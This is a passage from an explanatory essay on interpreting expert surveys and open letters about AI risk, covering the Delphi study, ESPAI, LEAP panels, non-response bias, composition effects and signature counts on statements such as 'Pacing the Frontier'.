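A Delphi study is designed to separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. Saeri and colleagues collected ratings and written reasons from their 272 experts in September 2025. In October the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, read the reasons anonymously given, and could revise their ratings. They repeated this step in November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

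The researchers asked about severity in an unusual way. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely each level was over the next five years. Two experts can agree on the average and disagree about what matters most:

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
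| Expert A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 3.15 |
| Expert B | 0 | 5 | 75 | 20 | 0 | 3.15 |

These invented experts both expect substantial harm on average. Expert A sees a 15% chance of catastrophe and expert B sees none.

The real panel's average severity scores clustered around "substantial", but the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as misaligned AI and extreme concentration of power, than about risks such as cybercrime.

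The study sets a strict threshold for consensus: more than 60% of answers must match the median exactly. If the median is 4 and 95 out of 100 experts answer 3, 4 or 5, there is still no consensus if only 55 of them answer 4. The researchers did not apply a threshold to severity, because experts answered by spreading points over five levels, which does not fit a threshold. The study therefore doesn't show that experts "agree" on at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from most of the 24 risks, because it reports an average of answers that varied widely.

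The estimates also depended on the wording of the question. The panel gave dangerous AI capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies added no further safeguards, and about 12% if they made practical, cost-effective efforts. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI-related harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. They acknowledge that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below 10%.

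The 272 experts on the panel rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists may be especially concerned about their own subject.

### Measuring spread

A simple measure of how far people differ is the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. When the answers are listed from lowest to highest, it is the difference between the one a quarter of the way up and the one three quarters of the way up. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the interquartile range is 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points. If all five answer 5%, it is zero.

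For ESPAI's general extinction question, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and an interquartile range of 19 points. The lower end of that range must lie between 0% and the median, so the upper end must lie between 19% and 24%. At least a quarter of respondents therefore gave 19% or more, while half gave 5% or less. On the loss-of-control question, the median was 10% and the range was 29 points, so at least a quarter gave 29% or more. People who answer 2% and people who answer 30% disagree about how large the risk is, even if both would tick a box marked "concerned".

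A confidence interval shows how precisely a survey has measured an average, but readers often mistake it for a measure of spread. The interval shrinks as the sample grows, even if the respondents disagree as much as before. The mean of 16.2% has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 17.4%, although the individual answers had a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the mean) of 23 points. Likewise, the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities has an interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, which describes the precision of the panel's average, not the range of its opinions.

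Disagreement between people is also different from uncertainty within one person. In ESPAI, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. If everyone in a field gave each of those outcomes 10%, they would all be uncertain about the future but in complete agreement. AI researchers are individually uncertain, and they also disagree about how uncertain to be.

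### Objections to ESPAI

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in ESPAI and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do, or the timeframe.

AI Impacts partly agrees. The questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% refers to each. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind. Shortening the result to "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore overstates it. But the vague wording does not seem to have inflated the answers, because the question that named a mechanism, loss of control, produced the highest ones.

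Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The assumption can change answers considerably. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, would answer 10% with the assumption and about 5% without it.

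His objection applies to the finding that 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance, and anyone quoting that figure should mention the condition. It cannot explain the other results, because the three extinction questions did not include that condition and respondents gave equal or higher answers to them.

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before answering. AI Impacts does not claim they do, and describes the forecasts as rough and often inconsistent. It argues that people used to say nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and that even rough guesses are enough to test that claim. This seems right, but most headlines use the survey more broadly than this argument supports, because the answers are much stronger evidence of what researchers believe than of what will happen.

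Other critics point to the survey's funding, which they link to the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of survey is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one funder. Much of the money went to respondents, to bring in people who would otherwise have ignored the invitation. The team published its analysis plan in advance and later released the anonymised data, which limits how much it could have skewed the results.

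A sponsor can still influence which questions get asked. ESPAI contains several questions about extinction because its designers think the subject is important, and a team with other priorities might have asked about it once or not at all. The choice of questions affects how much attention the answers get more than it affects the answers themselves. The Delphi study also had a sponsor, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the study's design, though Saeri and colleagues say the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis.

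### Who did not reply

Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from people who do not. Two of ESPAI's critics were invited to take part but did not. Dietterich read the questions and declined because he disliked their perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally does not answer strangers who ask her to do more work. Refusals like Dietterich's distort the result directly because they stem from the person's views, while non-responses like Mitchell's distort it only if busy people hold different views.

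AI Impacts tried to limit both kinds with the payment, at least four reminders and the vague invitation. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and they are the most likely to have left because of the content. Of those who took part, 95% finished, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even if the missing few had all been the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

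The researchers also compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using public information about their careers.

- People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but their median answer on extinction was 5%, the same as academics'.
- Women were 66% as common among respondents. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of either group.
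- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. Seniority made little difference to views on extremely bad outcomes.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply. Respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave a median of 10% on extinction, against 5% for those from Europe and North America, so a higher response from Asia might have raised the overall figure.

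These tests cover careers and demographics, but people with identical careers can disagree about AI. Two other results address opinion more directly. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, so that figure was not produced by an excess of committed worriers in the sample. And when AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely, which would be unlikely in a sample full of alarmists. Neither result rules out a milder bias, in which people who were vaguely uneasy about AI were somewhat more likely to accept the invitation.

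### What a 15% response can establish

Some arithmetic shows how much a milder bias would matter. Take the finding that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and suppose that 15% of the people invited answered. The true share among everyone invited is:

0.15 × (share among respondents) + 0.85 × (share among non-respondents)

Nobody knows the last number, but it must lie between 0% and 100%. That gives two limits:

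- Lowest possible: 0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 0% = 5.7%
- Highest possible: 0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 100% = 90.7%

Without assumptions about the people who did not respond, the survey shows only that the true share is between 6% and 91%. A larger sample would not narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same. The range for the UCL survey is even wider, from about 0.1% to 96%, because fewer than 4% of the people invited answered its open question.

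These limits are so wide because they allow for absurd cases, such as every single non-respondent being unworried. It is more useful to ask how strong the bias would have to be to overturn a particular claim. Suppose that researchers who gave at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Out of every 100 respondents, 38 gave at least 10% and 62 did not. To undo the bias, count each of the 38 as half a person:

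19 / (19 + 62) = 23%

If worried experts were twice as likely to reply as others, the true share would be 23%, not the observed 38%. That bias would be larger than any demographic gap AI Impacts measured, the largest of which was about 1.6 to 1. If worried experts were instead half as likely to reply, the true share would be 55%.

The calculation shows that non-response bias could overturn some claims much more easily than others. "More than one researcher in ten gives at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome" would be false only if such researchers had been at least five and a half times as likely to reply as the others. "Most researchers give it at least a 5% chance" is much less secure. In the survey 58% of respondents did, but there would be no majority among researchers overall if those who did had been only 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest. The median of 5% on that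 question would fall below 5% at the same point, though not necessarily by much.

AI Impacts therefore has good reason to say that serious concern extends well beyond a handful of activists, but less reason to treat the exact median as reliable. The Delphi study does not support even the claim about widespread concern, because some panellists nominated themselves or came through professional networks, and there is no complete list of invitations to compare them with. Where the researchers could count invitations, 163 of 826 experts (20%) completed the survey.

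### A checklist for any new survey

1. Note any condition in the question, such as an assumption that a technology will exist or that nobody will add safeguards.
2. Check whether the headline number is a share of people or a probability that people gave.
3. See whether the researchers tried a second wording on a random part of the sample, and put more trust in results that hold under both.
4. If coders sorted written answers, read the neighbouring categories before quoting one of them.
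5. Work out the response rate again by dividing the answers analysed by the invitations sent.
6. Calculate how much readier to reply the people with the quoted view must have been for the claim to fail.
7. Look for quartiles or the full range of answers, and do not accept a narrow confidence interval as a sign of agreement.

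## Testing whether concern has risen over time

Showing that experts have grown more worried requires asking the same kind of people the same question at two different times. Very little of the existing evidence meets that standard. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) provides a useful early reading from a 2012–13 survey, but no later survey has the same mix of respondents. ESPAI has used nearly identical questions to survey authors at leading AI conferences since 2016, though the respondents differ from round to round. LEAP comes closest because it surveys the same people repeatedly, but it started only in mid-2025, and the first question it repeated was about the size of AI's impact, not about harm.

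Comparing surveys with different samples and questions can produce very large apparent trends. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience averaged 50.5% before the talk, while ESPAI's mean in 2023 was 16.2%. This difference does not show that expert concern tripled in under three years, because the Harvard audience was self-selected and answered a different question.

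### A baseline from 2012–13

Computer scientists were considering the danger long before these surveys. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that included a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

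Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups to take their survey, and 170 replied. The respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, as ESPAI's respondents later did. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
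|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom's overall mean was 18%, and ESPAI's means were 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. These figures don't establish that concern halved in a decade, because Müller and Bostrom's mean depended heavily on which groups they surveyed and who replied. People from the two conferences on general intelligence were the most worried, and they made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who replied. If all four groups had replied at the same rate, the mean would have been about 12%. If Müller and Bostrom had surveyed only the Greek association and the most-cited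 authors, it would have been about 7%, and concern would seem to have doubled by 2022.

The definition of high-level machine intelligence also changed. Müller and Bostrom meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is less demanding than ESPAI's requirement that machines beat people at every task. That helps explain why their median respondent expected a 50% chance of such machines by 2040, two decades before the date from ESPAI's 2016 round.

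### When the sample changes and nobody's mind does

A composition effect is a change in a group's average that comes from a change in who belongs to the group, while no individual changes their mind. Suppose a survey covers engineers, who all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and safety researchers, who all put it at 25%. When safety researchers are 5% of the sample, the mean is:

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%

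Now suppose the safety field grows until it supplies 20% of the sample:

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 25% = 9%

The mean has risen by half, even though every engineer still says 5% and every safety researcher still says 25%. The median stays at 5% because most respondents are still engineers.

Analysts can check for this by recalculating the later average with the earlier proportions. In the example, that brings the mean back to 6%, so none of the rise came from a change of mind. The same check can uncover a real rise that the raw average hides. If everyone becomes two points more worried while the share of safety researchers drops from 20% to 5%, the mean becomes:

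0.95 × 7% + 0.05 × 27% = 8%

It has fallen from 9% to 8%, although every individual is more worried than before.

Reweighting works only for characteristics that the researchers recorded, and it may be hard to guess which one matters. Grace and colleagues found that in all three ESPAI rounds from 2016 to 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. In 2023, the respondents with degrees from Asia also gave a higher median chance of extinction. If people educated in Asia become a larger share of conference authors, the average forecast date will move earlier and the average risk estimate may rise, even if no one has changed their mind.

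Following the same people over time avoids the problem. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes an attempt to do this by also contacting everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. But the headline ESPAI results come from a new sample of authors each time.

### ESPAI from 2016 to 2023

Almost all the questions in the 2023 round were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but the sample was broader. The 2016 and 2022 rounds surveyed researchers who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 round added three more conferences and a journal.

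| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Publication venues covered | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving that outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
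| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The results table in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives medians for the 2016 round, so the comparison of means starts in 2022.

Researchers' median estimate of the probability of the worst outcome did not change over seven years, but the mean and the share giving at least 10% both fell. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean dropped by five percentage points and the share by ten. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if only half of the 2022 respondents answered this question, and their answers varied as widely as those on the 2023 extinction question, a five-point drop in the mean would be nearly four standard errors.

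The median did not reflect this because people answer in round numbers. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the probability of the worst outcome at 0%, and 48% put it at 10% or more. If just over 2% of respondents had moved up to 10%, the median would have doubled from 5% to 10%. In 2023, the share answering 10% or more was ten percentage points lower, but the median was still 5%.

The fall came in the year after the launch of ChatGPT, when two widely publicised letters warned about AI and governments began to discuss regulation, so most people would have expected a rise. The additional venues probably do not explain the fall, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. The response rate was also similar, at 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. The median answers to ESPAI's direct questions about extinction, which AI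 Impacts introduced in 2022, did not change. In both years they were 5% for extinction from AI advances and 10% for extinction from a failure to control AI. The results are good evidence against a rise in researchers' estimates of catastrophe between 2022 and 2023, and weaker evidence of a fall.

Hope changed more than fear did between 2016 and 2022. The median probability of an "extremely good" outcome halved, from 20% to 10%, while the median for "extremely bad" stayed put. (Each figure is the middle answer for one outcome taken separately, so the five medians need not add up to 100%.)

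Support for safety work rose much more clearly. In 2016, 49% of respondents said society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it currently did, and 69% said so in 2022. The share saying "much more" rose from 14% to 33%. Because the question was relative to the current level, someone who wanted a fixed amount of safety research would have become less likely to say "more" as the field grew. The actual rise in support may therefore be larger than the measured rise.

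But answers to the safety question don't show what respondents were worried about. AI Impacts gave them examples of safety research that included work on long-term existential risk, but also methods for making algorithms easier to interpret and policy research on spreading AI's benefits. A researcher who thinks the idea of extinction is absurd could therefore still want much more safety research.

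The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is hard to use as a midpoint because its wording may have affected the answers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports part of the survey, found that 68% wanted AI safety prioritised more, and compares that with 47% in 2016 (AI Impacts' own figure is 49%). Those figures would place nearly all of the rise before 2020. But the 2019 survey described safety as making AI systems more robust, trustworthy and faithful to their operators' intentions, which few engineers would oppose. It also reworded the question about an extremely bad outcome, for which the median probability was 2%. A graph that joined it to ESPAI would show the median falling from 5% to 2% and then recovering, but the wording could account for the whole dip.

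### Why the dates moved and the risk did not

The best-supported change in ESPAI is the shift toward earlier expected dates between 2022 and 2023. The date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier, and forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both rounds.

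The exact year depends on analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. But the shift does not seem to come from those choices. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who had directly stated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, and a difference that large would almost never appear if there had been no real shift (p = 0.0001).

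Forecasts did not move in a consistent direction over the previous six years. From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier, while the date for automating every occupation moved 28 years later. AI Impacts described the first timeline as having become "about eight years shorter". The remaining wait did fall from 45 years to 37, but mostly because six years had passed.

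The wording of the risk question gives one reason why earlier dates need not raise the stated risk. Because it assumes that the machines will exist and asks about the long run, the date of arrival drops out. Take a researcher who keeps the chance of a catastrophe from such machines at 5% but raises the chance that they exist by 2050 from 40% to 55%. If any disaster would follow soon after the machines arrive, then:

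- Risk by 2050 before the change: 0.40 × 5% = 2%
- Risk by 2050 after the change: 0.55 × 5% = 2.75%

This researcher has good reason to worry more about the next few decades but would still answer 5% to ESPAI's question. Their answer to the version of the extinction question with a hundred-year limit would hardly change either, since 2047 and 2060 are both well within a century.

One problem with this explanation is that earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare, which should make a catastrophe more likely once the machines exist. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists for their reasoning in 2026, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises risk for this reason. If ESPAI's respondents thought the same way, their estimates should have risen in 2023. They may also have become more confident that people could control AI, after using systems that mostly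 followed instructions. Or many may never have connected the two questions and just written down a small round number in each survey. Such answers could explain the steady median but not the lower mean, and we cannot tell from the published averages which explanation is right.

A fourth round took place in 2024, and AI Impacts has published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The subtitle suggests that expected dates moved earlier again, but it does not show that the estimated risk rose, because respondents could already have been called "uncertain" and worried about safety in 2016. The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents, compared with 2,778 the year before, so anyone comparing the two rounds should first check whether the mix of people changed.

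### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP to survey a fixed panel repeatedly. Since June 2025, the institute has surveyed more than 300 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers about once a month, and it plans to continue through 2028. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. Participants write down their reasons, and many questions are about whether something will happen by a stated date, so the institute can later check whose forecasts were accurate.

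The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers that the same people gave, nine months apart, to a question about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. The institute asked the question in wave 1 and repeated it for the first time in wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10.

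| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes cannot be due to a different mix of respondents, because the people are the same. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. But individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one. The rest stayed within one level of their original forecast.

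Panels have problems too. The comparison covers 264 experts and superforecasters, so at least a quarter of the original panel is missing, and people who kept answering may differ from those who stopped. Panelists who made AI forecasts every month for nine months have also thought about the subject more than most of their colleagues, which may have changed their minds.

This result also doesn't measure concern, because a larger impact could be good or bad. A panelist could move AI from level 7 to level 9 after deciding that it will cure cancer or that it will end democracy. In wave 8, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The result does show that experts now expect AI to matter more, which fits ESPAI's earlier dates.

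The institute asked experts directly about harm in wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Their median estimate was a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. They thought that if such an event happens, it is as likely as not to come by 2035. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

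This threshold is low compared with ESPAI's, since a single train crash can kill 50 people. Comparing the 62% with ESPAI's 5% therefore can't show that concern has multiplied. The 62% will help measure a trend when the institute asks the question again.

For a disaster in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, the experts' medians for 2100 were 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For 2050 they were 1% and 5%. Splitting the question this way shows another route by which concern can grow. Suppose a forecaster accepts the 2100 figures and, leaving aside anything between slow and rapid, raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40%:

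- Before: 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.6%
- After: 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 2% = 5.2%

The overall risk has gone up by almost half, although neither of the scenario estimates has changed.

To work out an overall risk for the real panel, a reader needs to know how likely its members think "rapid" progress is by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked the experts to forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists will, in 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the best match for what happened. The average forecast was 23%, which LEAP's first report mistakenly presented as the average expert's probability of rapid progress.

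Two panelists can give the same forecast of the vote and hold quite different beliefs about AI. One thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance and trusts the panel to recognise it unanimously, with no false alarms. Another thinks it has only a 10% chance, but expects 95% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it even if it does not:

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%

Readers pointed out the error, and in November 2025 the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute sensibly asked panelists to forecast the vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, and a count of votes will give a definite answer for scoring the forecasts. But nobody can be sure how panelists understood the question, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it. If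 the average rises in a later wave, panelists may have changed their minds about AI or about one another, or they may just have read the question more carefully.

### Periods without comparable data

No survey from before 2016 matches a later one closely enough to measure a change in concern. Between 2016 and 2022, the only measurement of concern among machine-learning researchers comes from the 2019 survey, which used reworded questions. AI Impacts lists no ESPAI round after 2024, and LEAP's first forecasts of major AI harm date from May and June 2026, so there are no matching risk estimates to compare across that period.

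The gap since mid-2026 matters most for current claims, because events have moved quickly. In wave 8, the median LEAP expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before that wave closed, the evaluation group METR measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. On 12 June, two days after wave 9 closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported fresh alarm among prominent scientists. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

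Many experts may well have become more worried over those months. But warnings come from people who chose to give them, and supporting a slowdown is different from estimating risk, so neither can replace a second survey. Asking the same panel wave 9's questions again would be the quickest way to find out.

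## Reading open letters and public warnings

A signature on an open letter shows that a person accepts the text, or is at least willing to appear under it, but not what share of the field agrees. Organisers publish the signatories' names, and nobody records who read the letter and declined. A survey team with a 15% response rate can at least work out how wrong its result might be, because it knows how many invitations it sent.

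A published list of signatories doesn't show how many people were asked to sign. Suppose the organisers of a letter send it to all 1,000 employees of one company, and 100 sign. At another company of the same size, they approach only 110 people who seem likely to agree, and again 100 sign. The two lists look the same, but 900 people at the first company received the letter and did not sign, while at the second ten declined and nobody knows what the other 890 think.

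Even the names on an open letter need checking. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Somebody added the name of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that he had not signed and that he disagreed with the letter's premise.

### What the main statements asked for

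FLI also organised a 2015 letter on research priorities and a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about extinction in May 2023. Civil-society organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

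| Date | Statement | Who signed | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | FLI research letter | Thousands of people, including many leading AI researchers | More research on making AI robust and beneficial |
| March 2023 | FLI pause letter | More than 30,000 people | An immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, with no measure named |
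| September 2025 | Call for red lines | More than 200 people and 70 organisations at launch | An international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do |
| October 2025 | FLI superintelligence statement | More than 100,000 people, including scientists, politicians and celebrities | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support |
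| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,324 employees of frontier companies by 2 August | US support for an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development |

*Pacing the Frontier* and the July 2026 employee statement are the same document. Reports give different numbers of signatories because people kept signing. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list, counted 1,134 on 28 July, the day of publication. The count was 1,224 a day later, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Field still gave 1,224 on 11 August, which understates the August total. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay with a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He links to the employees' statement but asks for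 much more.

Between 2015 and 2026, signers moved from asking for research towards asking for a slowdown under certain conditions, but their requests did not become steadily bolder. Signers of the March 2023 pause letter asked companies to stop at once, whereas the employees who signed in July 2026 asked governments to prepare so that a slowdown would be possible later.

The bigger change was in who signed. The heads of the leading companies did not sign the pause letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so researchers could have done little with the extra time. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Yet he signed the extinction statement two months after the pause letter appeared. His signature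 could not be counted as support for early action in general, because he did not support a pause, the main early action then under discussion.

The requests also came to include conditions gradually. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for companies to stop work when tests find dangerous capabilities, observes that earlier calls for a moratorium were not tied to such tests. The two most recent statements set conditions, but their defaults are opposite. Under the superintelligence statement, development stops until scientists agree that it is safe, whereas under *Pacing the Frontier* it continues, and governments and companies gain the ability to slow it if they need to. Someone who supports the second arrangement may well reject the first.

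### Agreement on words

Short, general wording attracts signatories who disagree about much else. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, all signed the 2015 research letter. By mid-2023, Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun was calling the idea preposterous. Both positions were consistent with the 2015 letter, which only recommended more research.

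The extinction statement is a single sentence that gives no probability, date or mechanism and proposes no measures. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% can both sign the statement, since even a 1% chance would justify making the risk a priority.

Letters that make more specific requests do not show why people signed them either. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the 2023 pause letter why they had signed. Relatively few of those who replied were worried about a looming threat to humanity, although much of the press had reported the letter as a warning of one.

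*Pacing the Frontier* includes 76 personal comments, which make disagreement among its signatories unusually easy to see. The statement warns that AI development may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that society "may need the option to buy time". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to plan for one. Another OpenAI signatory, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause.

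The signatories had asked for tools, but *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7, 2026), a CNN story carried by a Los Angeles station, reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories. "They don't want a pause," he told Fortune's Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

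Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the vagueness is a strength because people could sign without deciding whether the time to slow down had come or endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks it makes the statement misleading, because a member of the public may take "address emerging risks" to be about security breaches like those companies already face, while a signatory may mean machines that replace humanity. Both agree that the text allows either reading. The signatures are therefore evidence of support for preparing to slow down, but not of how many signatories want to slow down now or fear extinction.

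### What 1,224 signatures can prove

A list of signatures does set a lower limit on support. If everyone who signed meant it, then:

minimum share who support the statement = signatures / people who could have signed

If 10,000 employees could have signed, 1,224 signatures would show that at least 12% support the statement. The views of the other 88% would be unknown, since they could include people who disagreed, people who never saw the statement, and people who agreed but do not sign petitions.

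The assumed total of 10,000 is much too low. On the evening of 28 July the AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures from three companies with the number of employees each had on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the figures:

| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
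| Total | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

With real headcounts, the lower limit falls from 12% to about 4%. Later signatures barely change it. Even if all 1,324 people on the list by 2 August had worked at these three companies, the figure would be 5%.

The counts are rough because Trask found the signatures by searching the web page for company names, which could also catch a company mentioned in a comment. But akrolsmir's slightly lower counts from the same day (533, 330 and 191) give a total of 4.0%, so any such error is small. Google's row may have a larger error, because the headcount seems to cover only DeepMind, while the signatories include someone from Google Cloud and most give their employer simply as Google. The minimum for DeepMind itself is therefore probably lower than 1.9%.

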